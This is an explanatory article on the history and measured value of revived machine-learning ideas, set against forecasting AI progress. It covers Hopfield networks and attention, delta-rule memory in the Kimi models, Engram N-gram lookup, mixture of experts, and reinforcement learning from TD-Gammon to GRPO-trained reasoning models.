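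This idea also had precedents. Krotov and Hopfield cite very similar models from 1986 to 1988 and thank a colleague for pointing out one of these papers, which suggests that they didn't know of it when they began.

In 2017 Mete Demircigil and others replaced the power with an exponential, which made capacity grow exponentially with the number of units. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, then extended the exponential version from units of ±1 to continuous values. They wanted a memory that could serve as a layer in a deep network, so it had to work with gradient descent and retrieve an item in a single step. Apart from constants, their energy for a state ξ and stored patterns x_j is

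E = ½ ξ · ξ − (1/β) log Σ_j exp(β x_j · ξ)

The second term lowers the energy when the state lines up with a stored pattern, and the first stops the state from growing without limit. Here β sets how sharply the memory favours the best match. The energy has zero slope where ξ equals a softmax-weighted average of the patterns, which gives the update

ξ_new = Σ_j softmax_j(β x_j · ξ) x_j

These weights are the same as those in transformer attention if the state is the query, the patterns are the keys and β is 1/√d. Multiplying the result by one more learned matrix turns the averaged keys into averaged values. Ramsauer and colleagues call the match surprising.

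Every memory so far computes a weighted sum of stored items. They differ mainly in how they set the weights.

| Memory | Weight on a stored item | Output | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network, 1982 | overlap with the current state | sign of the weighted sum of patterns | about 0.138N random patterns |
| Additive fast weights, 1991 | dot product of key and query | weighted sum of values | d items without interference |
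| Softmax attention, 2014–2017 | exponential of the score, scaled to add up to 1 | weighted average of values | keeps every item, so memory grows with the text |
| Dense associative memory, 2016 | roughly the (n−1)th power of the overlap | sign of the weighted sum of patterns | proportional to N^(n−1) |
| Modern Hopfield network, 2020 | exponential of the overlap, scaled to add up to 1 | weighted average of patterns | exponential in d |

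"Exponential" in the last row describes how the capacity grows, not how large it is in a small network. In one example that Ramsauer and colleagues work out, with 75 dimensions, their formula guarantees storage of only about 11 patterns.

The equivalence is also narrower than the title of their paper may suggest. According to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), the update matches a single attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) without the learned matrices that normally produce queries, keys and values. A Hopfield network may also repeat its update until it settles, while a transformer applies each layer once before moving on to a different one. Dehghani concludes that it is accurate to call attention a modern Hopfield update, but that a transformer is not the Hopfield network of 1982.

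The 1982 and 1991 designs in the table both lack the exponential weighting that lets attention pick one item out of thousands. Hopfield networks with an exponential appeared only in 2017, the same year as the transformer, and the version whose update matches attention followed in 2020.

### What the original papers cite

Bahdanau and colleagues name one similar approach, a 2013 system by Alex Graves that generated handwriting. As it wrote, it moved a window along the text, but only forwards, which would not work for translation because languages order their words differently. Their reference list contains no paper on fast weights or Hopfield networks. They evidently knew of some work from Schmidhuber's group, since they cite the 1997 paper on LSTM networks by Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, as well as a thesis Hochreiter wrote as Schmidhuber's student in Munich in 1991, the year of the fast-weight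 report. They cite both for a different problem, the fading of error signals in recurrent networks.

The transformer paper has 40 references, 34 of them from 2013 or later. They include Bahdanau and colleagues' paper, the LSTM paper and papers on several recent networks with attention or an external memory, but nothing on fast weights or Hopfield networks. Vaswani and colleagues say they wanted to speed up training by avoiding step-by-step processing, and to shorten the path between distant words. Schmidhuber, by contrast, wanted fast weights to be an alternative to ordinary recurrence that would give a network more changeable memory for each weight it had to train, according to Irie and Gershman.

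Vaswani or some of his colleagues may well have seen Ba's paper connecting fast weights with attention, even though they do not cite it. It came out a year before the transformer, and they cite another 2016 paper by Ba, on a method for stabilising training. An early draft or a recollection from the team could show that the fast-weights paper influenced them. Without such evidence, the citations and stated motives suggest that the transformer grew out of the attention research of the preceding three or four years.

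### The dispute over credit

In *Munich 1991*, an essay from June 2026, Schmidhuber calls his technical report of 26 March 1991 "the first kind of Transformer", describing it as an unnormalised linear transformer and the predecessor of the 2017 design. He has good grounds for claiming priority on the mechanism, because the derivation above is correct. A follow-up paper from 1993 also used the phrase "internal spotlights of attention". The 1991 design has an advantage over the standard transformer, since its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input.

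akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter article written with AI support, accepts the mathematics and agrees that later researchers should cite the early reports. But the article argues that an idea in a 1991 report is not the same as a system that works at scale. The transformer combined scaled attention, several heads, position information, normalisation and a training recipe in a form that suited modern chips.

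Some of these additions clearly mattered. In tests by Vaswani and colleagues, using one attention head instead of eight lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 points, and using two layers instead of six lowered it by 2.1. Those tests did not remove the softmax, but linear transformers do. They have modern layers, training data and hardware, and differ from the standard transformer mainly in using the older kind of memory. Irie and Gershman report that their performance "largely lags behind" that of the standard transformer, although later versions with better update rules do better. Irie is one of Schmidhuber's co-authors, so he is unlikely to be biased against the older work. This comparison is probably the closest we have to a test of whether the 1991 memory could have produced the transformer's results, and it suggests that the original additive version would have fallen well short.

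That leaves Schmidhuber's claim to priority intact, but forecasters need to know whether someone who read the 1991 report could have predicted what was coming.

### Equivalence as evidence for forecasters

Nearly any successful method resembles something in an old paper, and attention resembles ideas in several. Outer-product memory alone goes back at least to Karl Steinbuch in 1961 and reappears in work by Kohonen (1972), Hopfield (1982) and Schmidhuber (1991). The kernel machines of 1964 use the same mathematics.

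Such a resemblance should change a forecaster's mind only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that historians could find a close precursor for 95% of the successful methods whose old papers would have given useful warning, and for 80% of those whose old papers would not. Finding a precursor then multiplies the odds that a search would have helped by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A forecaster who began at 50% should move to about 54%.

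Someone reading the fast-weight papers in 2013 would also have had to choose among rival designs. Ramsauer and colleagues list several other types of memory proposed for recurrent networks, including holographic representations and tensor products. Nothing in the fast-weight formula shows that it is the most promising of these. The reader would also have had to guess that the memory needed a softmax, that it could replace recurrence altogether, and that it would work well in a deep stack of layers trained on millions of sentences.

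Much of the influence ran from transformers to the older Hopfield networks, because the transformer's success gave researchers a reason to return to them. The revival therefore could not have served as a warning of the transformer. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) describes a "major revival" of associative memories and credits both Krotov and Hopfield's paper and the link with attention. Ramsauer and colleagues used their network as a layer in other systems and reported record results on several specialised tasks, including two drug-design datasets. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) uses a more general Hopfield network to design a new attention layer.

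An equivalence is more useful for predicting what happens after someone notices it. Once Schlag and colleagues knew that linear attention was an additive memory, they could predict that it would fail when a text contained more items than the keys had dimensions. They confirmed this on artificial retrieval tasks, and they had a remedy from 1960 to try. A forecaster who read their paper in 2021 had a specific lead: a known defect in a current method, an old technique that addressed it, and first experiments in which the technique helped.

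## How much do revived components add to today's language models?

Delta-rule memory has moved from small experiments into one of the largest open language models, but its measured gain is modest. In a controlled test by Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, a network that used it in three quarters of its attention layers needed about 14% less training compute to reach a given loss. The larger benefit was that the model generated text about six times faster after a very long input. Lookup tables built on N-grams, a technique from the 1940s, have given a similar or smaller gain. Mixture of experts, an idea from 1991, has given a larger gain, perhaps a factor of 2 in compute, but even that is far less than ten years of progress.

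### From DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention

DeltaNet, the delta-rule memory that Schlag and colleagues built in 2021, had two practical weaknesses. It processed text one step at a time, which wastes most of a graphics chip's capacity, and it kept an outdated item until a later key overlapped with it.

Songlin Yang and others dealt with the first weakness in 2024 by processing the text in chunks. They packed each run of small matrix updates into a few large multiplications, using a method from numerical linear algebra that dates from 1987, so one old technique helped to bring back another. Gated DeltaNet, from the same year, dealt with the second by shrinking the whole memory slightly before each write:

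W_t = α_t W_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − α_t W_(t−1) k_t) ⊗ k_t

The network computes a forgetting rate α between 0 and 1 for each token (a word or piece of a word). If α stays at 0.9 and no later key overlaps with an item, 12% of the item is left after 20 tokens.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which gives each of the 128 entries of a key its own forgetting rate. An entry that keeps 99.9% of its content at each token still has 90% after 100 tokens, while one that keeps 90% at each token loses nearly everything. Separate rates normally make the calculation slow. KDA restricts the form of the update so that it needs fewer matrix multiplications, which makes it roughly twice as fast as the general form.

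They also trained tiny two-layer models to repeat a random sequence backwards, recall values by key, and keep track of 64 stacks of items. KDA was the most accurate on all three tasks. Mamba2, a rival design with a forgetting mechanism but no delta rule, failed all of them, so the delta rule's error correction seems to matter, at least at this size.

Each KDA unit stores only one matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text is. Kimi Linear is therefore a hybrid, with one layer of full attention after every three KDA layers.

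### Kimi Linear against full attention

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Each model had 48 billion parameters and used 3 billion of them per token. One used full attention throughout, one was a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, and one was Kimi Linear. The table shows some of their scores before fine-tuning, and the last row is the average of eight long-text scores.

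| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 71.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| Long texts, average | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The paper's abstract claims too much when it reports a sizeable margin "across all evaluated tasks". Kimi Linear only tied with full attention on MATH, and it scored lower on two of the long-text tests and, after fine-tuning, on LiveBench and EvalPlus. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did worse than full attention on long texts, so Kimi Linear's advantage there depended on the separate forgetting rates added in 2025.

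Other details were just as important. In smaller test models, Kimi Linear had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 5.65, compared with 5.77 for full attention. Either of two changes alone made it worse than full attention. Using 15 KDA layers for each full-attention layer instead of 3 raised perplexity to 5.82, and changing the function in the gate on each layer's output raised it to 5.81. A team that tried the old idea with the wrong gate function could reasonably have concluded that it did not work.

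Zhang and colleagues measured efficiency by training models of five sizes and fitting a scaling law to each design. Kimi Linear had a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16, equivalent to a loss about 0.8% lower at equal compute. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the figure used earlier, that gain equals five to six weeks of growth.

It is unclear how the gain changes with scale. The fitted curves are

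full attention: L = 2.3092 × C^(−0.0536)

Kimi Linear: L = 2.2879 × C^(−0.0527)

Full attention has the slightly larger exponent, so the curves slowly converge. Taken literally, they imply a gain of about 1.18 for the smallest of the five models, 1.14 for the largest, and none at very roughly 2,000 times the largest model's compute. Five models are too few to determine the exponents that precisely, and Zhang and colleagues, who reused settings tuned for full attention, expect that tuning them for KDA would improve its curve. Kimi Linear also kept its lead in the 48-billion-parameter comparison, which took about 20 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Still, these results give no evidence that the gain grows with scale.

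The savings on long texts are much larger. Only a quarter of Kimi Linear's layers have to keep a key and a value for every token, which cuts the memory needed for keys and values by up to 75%. After a million tokens, it took 1.84 milliseconds to write each new token, compared with 11.48 for full attention. Much of that speedup came from using the freed memory to serve more requests at once. With a single request, it was 2.2 times as fast. It read an input of a million tokens 2.9 times as fast, but was no faster on inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The savings therefore matter most for AI agents and reasoning models, which process very long texts.

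Two other groups have found gains from Gated DeltaNet hybrids. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fitted scaling laws to such a hybrid and to the transformer Olmo 3, and reports that the hybrid learned more from the same amount of data. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers also had a slightly lower predicted loss than the transformer, by 0.02 to 0.05. That is a clear advance on older linear transformers, although low average loss does not guarantee that a model can find one detail in a long document.

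The second group, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, compared three models of 25 billion parameters on nine benchmarks in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The full-attention model averaged 49.9, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8, and a hybrid whose less compute-intensive layers attended only to the last 128 tokens averaged 51.2. This last model therefore achieved about a third of the improvement without any delta-rule memory.

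### Kimi K3 and its 2.5-fold gain

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), the model has 93 layers and 2.78 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104.2 billion per token. KDA is used in 69 of the layers, arranged in 23 groups of three. A full-attention layer follows each group, and a final full-attention layer comes at the end.

In its announcement, Kimi (2026) reports that K3 improves scaling efficiency about 2.5 times over its predecessor, Kimi K2. That figure covers all the changes between the two models, not only the delta rule. K3 also has Attention Residuals, which let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on, and it runs a smaller share of its experts for each token. Moonshot also improved its training methods and data. If the gain of 1.16 times from the smaller models carried over to K3, the other changes would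 account for a factor of about 2.2. This is only a rough estimate, because Zhang and colleagues measured the 1.16 on short texts and far smaller models.

Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes most of the new parts, including KDA, as more efficient versions of existing ones, with Attention Residuals as the exception. Making them efficient in practice took a lot of engineering. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* lists purpose-built chip code for KDA and new software for spreading the experts over many chips. Moonshot also had to write a new way to reuse work across requests that begin with the same text, because KDA's memory is a running total that can't simply be cut off at an earlier word.

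Moonshot acknowledges that K3's overall performance trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models in its comparison, so whatever KDA contributed, it did not produce a jump at the frontier.

### N-gram models and Engram

An N-gram is a run of N words. Claude Shannon used N-grams to model English in 1948, and they later became the standard way to predict the next word. A trigram model, which looks at two words to predict a third, works by counting:

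P(third word | first two words) = count(all three together) / count(first two together)

If "Princess of" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of texts and "Wales" follows it 700 times, a trigram model gives "Wales" a probability of 70%. This takes almost no computation, but the model uses only the previous two words. It also needs examples of each combination, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10^15 trigrams, nearly all of which never occur. Neural networks can generalise from similar words, and they replaced N-gram models in most language work. Some researchers kept using N-grams inside neural systems, so the technique was never completely dormant.

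A transformer has no table in which to look up a common phrase, so it has to work out the phrase's meaning over several layers of calculation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which a model needs about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. The paper proposes Engram, a lookup module that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek developed with Peking University. Engram works in four steps.

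1. Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. It then takes the last two and the last three tokens as keys.
2. A hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles its input into a number, turns each key into a row number in a table. Different phrases can land on the same row, so Engram uses eight functions and eight tables for each length of key. Two phrases are very unlikely to collide in all eight.
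3. It fetches a learned vector from each row and joins the vectors together. These vectors take the place of the old counts.
4. A gate decides how much of the result to use. The gate is σ(h · k / √d), where h is the network's current state, k comes from the fetched vector, d is their length, and σ squeezes the score to between 0 and 1. If the phrase does not fit the context, the gate moves towards 0.

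Of the classic N-gram model, only the use of short word sequences as keys remains. The gate borrows its formula from attention.

### Engram at equal size and compute

Enlarging the table adds parameters to a model, so a fair test has to remove the same number from elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues took them from the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, keeping total parameters and training compute fixed. In a model of 9.9 billion parameters, moving about a fifth of the inactive parameters into the table lowered the loss by 0.8%, from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Moving much more than that raised the loss again, because a table cannot do the experts' computation.

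They then trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts to choose from, and the other had 55 experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The model with the table scored 2 to 5 points higher on most benchmarks, including 3.0 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 5.0 on BBH and 2.4 on MATH. Its gains across all the benchmarks ranged from 0.2 to 7.5 points.

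The training record gives a more direct measure of efficiency. The Engram model reached the other model's final loss after 46,000 steps instead of 50,000, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.09. Training compute currently grows by that much in about three weeks. The true gain may be slightly larger, since a model usually reaches a lower loss at a given step if its run is planned to end there.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at why the lookup table helped. The Engram model's fifth layer was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the ordinary model, which fits the idea that the table does some of the early layers' work. When they switched off the table after training, the model kept only 29% of its score on the trivia test TriviaQA but 93% on a reading-comprehension test. Because the model was trained to use the table, the trivia result overstates how much worse a model trained without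 one would do.

Engram also saves expensive memory on the graphics chip. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the vectors before the network uses them, and the table can be kept in ordinary memory. With a 100-billion-parameter table stored this way, the models lost less than 3% of their speed.

### Engram in larger models

DeepSeek put Engram into a production model within months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables. DeepSeek dropped a small convolution from the module because its benefit did not justify the added complexity. The model matches a much larger predecessor on several benchmarks, but the two also differ in attention design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate Engram's contribution.

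The Qwen team got mixed results when it repeated the fixed-size test. The loss fell from 1.202 to 1.197 with a quarter of the parameters in the table, so the best split was similar to the one Cheng and colleagues found. But the benchmarks showed "no clear improvement over the MoE-only baseline" (MoE stands for mixture of experts), and the MMLU score fell slightly, from 68.3 to 67.7. The team also found no consistent benefit from merging similar tokens, which Cheng and colleagues count among the three most important parts of the design.

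Training length might explain some of the disagreement. The Qwen team trained its N-gram test models on 300 tokens per active parameter, while the 27-billion-parameter Engram model was trained on about 70. With more training, the ordinary network may learn the common phrases anyway. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the two teams also used different data and model designs.

Adding a table without removing experts worked better. The average over nine benchmarks rose from 45.4 to 47.9, with very little extra computation. Larger tables kept lowering the loss, but the benchmark scores soon levelled off. The Qwen team included 51 billion parameters of N-gram tables in its final model. So N-gram lookup is probably best understood as a way to add capacity with little extra computation. The evidence that it uses a fixed number of parameters better than experts do is weaker.

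### Mixture of experts

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. Several small networks, the experts, receive the same input x, and a gating network decides how much each should count:

y = Σ_i g_i(x) E_i(x)

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its share of the total. As the experts and the gate train together, each expert specialises in the inputs the gate assigns to it.

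In this form the method saves no computation, because every expert runs on every input. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues built a large language model that ran only the few experts to which the gate gave the highest shares. This let a model have many more parameters without more calculation per token. Their paper cited the 1991 paper and more than two decades of research that followed it, so this was a continuing line of work that became far more useful, rather than a forgotten idea that returned.

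Cheng and colleagues also trained a 4.1-billion-parameter dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. It can be compared directly with the 26.7-billion-parameter mixture of experts, which used the same 3.8 billion active parameters and the same training data.

| Measure | Dense | Mixture of experts | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 |
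| MMLU | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 |

Replacing the dense model with a mixture of experts lowered the loss by 0.134, about 11 times as much as adding Engram did afterwards. The factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues found equals roughly six months of growth in training compute, but it covers only arithmetic, not memory. The mixture of experts here has to store more than six times as many parameters as the dense model.

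A mixture-of-experts model also needs a way to balance the load among its experts. Without one, the gate tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the chips that hold the others stand idle. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 6 of its 384 experts for each token and continually adjusts its gate to even out the load. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 and has its own balancing method.

### What the old ideas needed

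All three techniques kept a simple core and changed much of what surrounded it.

| Technique | Kept | Added | Compute-equivalent gain | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-rule memory | correcting a stored value by its error | forgetting rates, fast chip code, some full attention | about 1.16 | large saving on long texts |
| N-gram lookup | short word sequences as keys | learned vectors, hashing, a gate | about 1.09 | cheap extra capacity |
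| Mixture of experts | specialised networks and a learned gate | running only a few experts, load balancing | about 2 | larger models for the same calculation |

If the three gains multiplied, the combined gain would be a factor of about 2.5. (The match with Kimi K3's figure is a coincidence, since K2 already used a mixture of experts.) The combined gain equals about eight months of growth in training compute, but it was spread over nearly a decade of adoption. Forecasters who extend a recent trend have probably already allowed for most of it.

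It is also hard to credit these gains to the old work because of what was added to it. Error correction seems essential to KDA, since Mamba2 failed without it, but the hybrid lost its advantage when Zhang and colleagues changed a gate unrelated to the delta rule. Cheng and colleagues report that OverEncoding, an earlier N-gram design that also used hashed lookup tables, did not meaningfully improve mixture-of-experts models.

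### What closed laboratories do not disclose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories that release their models' weights. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their leading models' parameter counts or layer types, or controlled tests of individual components. Google has disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 models use a mixture of experts, but not the number of experts or how much they improve the models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the strongest models already contain delta-rule layers or N-gram tables. If they do, then with K3 and V4.1-Flash open developers are catching up, and the trend at the frontier already includes the gains. If they do not, closed laboratories can adopt both techniques from public papers and code, and could expect gains of about the size measured here.

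Failures are even harder to find, because laboratories tend to publish tests of the components they kept. The published gains are therefore probably larger than a typical old idea would deliver. The Qwen team's fixed-size test is one of the few disappointing results to be published, and the team published it only because they found another use for the same technique.

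## Did the return of reinforcement learning cause jumps?

A strong backgammon program in 1992, DeepMind's Atari agent in 2013, AlphaGo in 2016 and the reasoning models that appeared in 2024 all used reinforcement learning. None was clearly ten years ahead of its trend. In the best-measured case, the first reasoning model was roughly a year ahead of trend on a broad index of benchmarks, and progress since then has been more than twice as fast as before. Researchers had never stopped using policy-gradient methods, whose basic form dates from 1992, so reasoning models did not revive a forgotten algorithm. What was new was a pretrained language model good enough to learn from these methods.

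### Three ways to learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and learns from rewards instead of being given the right answers. A reward may come long after the actions that led to it, so the system must work out which actions to credit.

Temporal-difference learning estimates how good each situation is. When the system moves from situation s to s′ and receives a reward r, it updates its estimate V:

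V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the step size, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, and one move later at 70%. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, it raises the earlier estimate to 61%. This resembles the delta rule, except that the target is another estimate instead of a known answer, so the program can learn before the game ends.

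Q-learning, from Chris Watkins's 1989 thesis, estimates the value of each action a in each situation:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum covers all actions a′ available at the next step. The formula assumes the best next action regardless of what the system actually does, so the system can learn from clumsy or outdated play.

Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions directly. Ronald Williams, a co-author of the 1986 backpropagation paper, published the basic version, REINFORCE, in 1992:

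θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | x)

θ stands for the network's weights, and π(a | x) is the probability it gives to action a in situation x. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the action more likely. R is the reward and b is a baseline, usually an average of past rewards, so the update favours actions that do better than usual.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 20% at θ = −1.386. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the baseline is 0.2, and the step size is 0.5.

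- If the model happens to give the right answer, the gradient is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The weight rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.32, which lifts the chance of a right answer to 25.6%.
- If it gives a wrong answer, the gradient is −0.2. The weight rises by 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.02, which lifts the chance to 20.3%.

Without the baseline, the two steps would be 0.4 and 0. The baseline leaves the average step at 0.08 but makes the steps vary less. REINFORCE is still noisy because it learns from random samples. According to *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), this noise led later methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) to add a second network, called a critic, that estimates how much reward to expect.

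### From checkers to Atari

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel developed a checkers program at IBM that used a form of temporal-difference learning. It moved its score for a position towards the score it found by looking several moves ahead. The program won a game against a strong American player in 1962, but in 1966 it lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world title. Few researchers took the learning method further until Richard Sutton, who knew and cited Samuel's work, revived it in 1988 and gave it a general form.

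Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, then combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network in TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. In 1992, the first version to face leading human players lost 13 points over 51 games. A later version, trained on 1.5 million games, lost one point over 40 games. That was a large improvement in about a year, but there is no good record of how earlier backgammon programs did against experts, so nobody can say how far ahead of the trend it was.

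Attempts to repeat the backgammon success in chess and Go went less well. According to DeepMind's 2013 paper on Atari games, many people believed that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore varied positions.

DeepMind's agent learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score, using Q-learning with a convolutional network. In 2013 it beat earlier methods on six of seven games. The 2015 version reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. Neural networks had often made Q-learning unstable. To prevent this, DeepMind trained the agent on random samples from a store of past play, an idea Long-Ji Lin had published in the early 1990s, and updated the network that supplied the learning targets only periodically. Without these two remedies, the score on the game Breakout fell from 317 to 3. It also fell to 3 when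 DeepMind replaced the deep network with a linear one, so Q-learning alone would have achieved very little.

The Atari benchmark was only about a year old when the first results came out. The results were much better than those of earlier methods, but the record was too short to establish a trend, so the gains can't be converted into years of progress at the earlier rate.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend in Go?

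AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined four pieces:

1. A convolutional network learned to imitate expert moves from about 30 million positions in human games.
2. A copy of it played against earlier versions of itself and improved by REINFORCE, until it won more than 80% of its games against the original.
3. A second network, the value network, learned from 30 million positions in such self-play games to predict the winner.
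4. During play, a tree search from 2006 used the imitation network to pick promising moves and the value network, along with quick simulated games, to judge the results.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

Handicaps, the extra stones a weaker player places on the board before the game starts, give a rough trend for computer Go. One program needed nine stones to beat a professional in August 2008, and another won with four in March 2014, an improvement of about 0.9 stones a year. At that rate, it would have taken about 4.5 more years for a program to win without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without one after only two years, so it was about 2.5 years ahead of the trend. It might well have won even while giving Lee a stone or two, and each stone would add about a year to that lead.

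These were single games against different opponents, so the estimate is loose. It also depends heavily on the period chosen. A program first won with four stones in 2012, so the trend from 2012 to 2014 would show no progress, and AlphaGo would look like an enormous jump.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs. On DeepMind's rating scale, AlphaGo on a single machine scored 2,890, and Crazy Stone, among the best earlier programs, scored 1,929. Without the value network, the one part of the playing program that came from self-play, AlphaGo still scored 2,416. So imitation of human games and tree search account for about half of the gap. Later, in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play, won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

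### Training on checkable answers

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with a model whose training it described in detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only learned to predict text. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked each final result against the known solution or ran the code against tests. The training rewarded accuracy and the right format equally, but did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

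Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek's model improved its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. This jump within a single training run came from the higher length limit, not from a new algorithm.

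The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is close to REINFORCE. It gives answer i the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

which takes the place of R − b. If one of four answers is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The group's average serves as the baseline, so GRPO needs no critic, which in PPO is usually about as large as the model itself. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) describes this as a break with a long trend of adding complexity to make training stable.

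GRPO keeps two later additions, a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model and a limit, called the clip, on how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability. DeepSeek reports that the clip setting mattered a great deal. But in the first reinforcement-learning stage for the final model, it set the clip so loosely that a token could become 11 times as likely before the upper limit took effect.

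In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared several algorithms on the same mathematics problems, tuning each one separately. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
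| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

REINFORCE achieved 93% of GRPO's improvement on the first model and 73% on the second. The version tested was not quite the 1992 algorithm, since it used PPO's clip. GRPO did better because it makes no update when every answer to a question is wrong, since all the rewards then equal the mean. REINFORCE, which gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, kept lowering the probability of all those answers, and this harmed training. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this hardly mattered.

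### The gain measured in compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates the gain from reasoning training in four steps.

1. Collect benchmark scores and training compute for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for any amount of pretraining compute.
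3. Find the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Divide by the compute of the ordinary model it probably came from.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o was about 9. Estimates of the gain of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet over Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think these gains plausibly exceed those from the transformer or from mixture of experts, at least on these benchmarks. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a gain of 10 equals about 20 months of growth, and a gain of 100 about 39 months.

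The range is wide partly because of the method. Suppose ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 75%, and another tenfold raises it to 90%. On that curve, an error of 3 points in a score near 50% changes the estimated gain by a factor of about 1.3, but the same error near 90% changes it by a factor of about 2.3. Ho and Berg also had few models to fit. They had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and some of the test questions may have leaked into the training data. They mention one bias in the other direction, which is that the later models on the curve also had better pretraining methods. This makes compute look more effective than it was and the gain from reasoning look smaller.

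The benefit was broad but uneven. Only about 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did hardly any better at creative writing, which is harder to grade automatically, or at guessing a photograph's location, which depends on vision.

### A one-off rise and a steeper trend

The April 2026 study by Epoch AI, which found a one-off rise and a faster trend on three of four measures, instead tested how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, could forecast each measure. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, predicted the scores of the next six months, and recorded the error. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. Comparing how well the curves fit the data would have rewarded those flexible enough to follow the noise.

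Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a mathematics index, and the time horizon from METR, an independent evaluator. The time horizon is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML.

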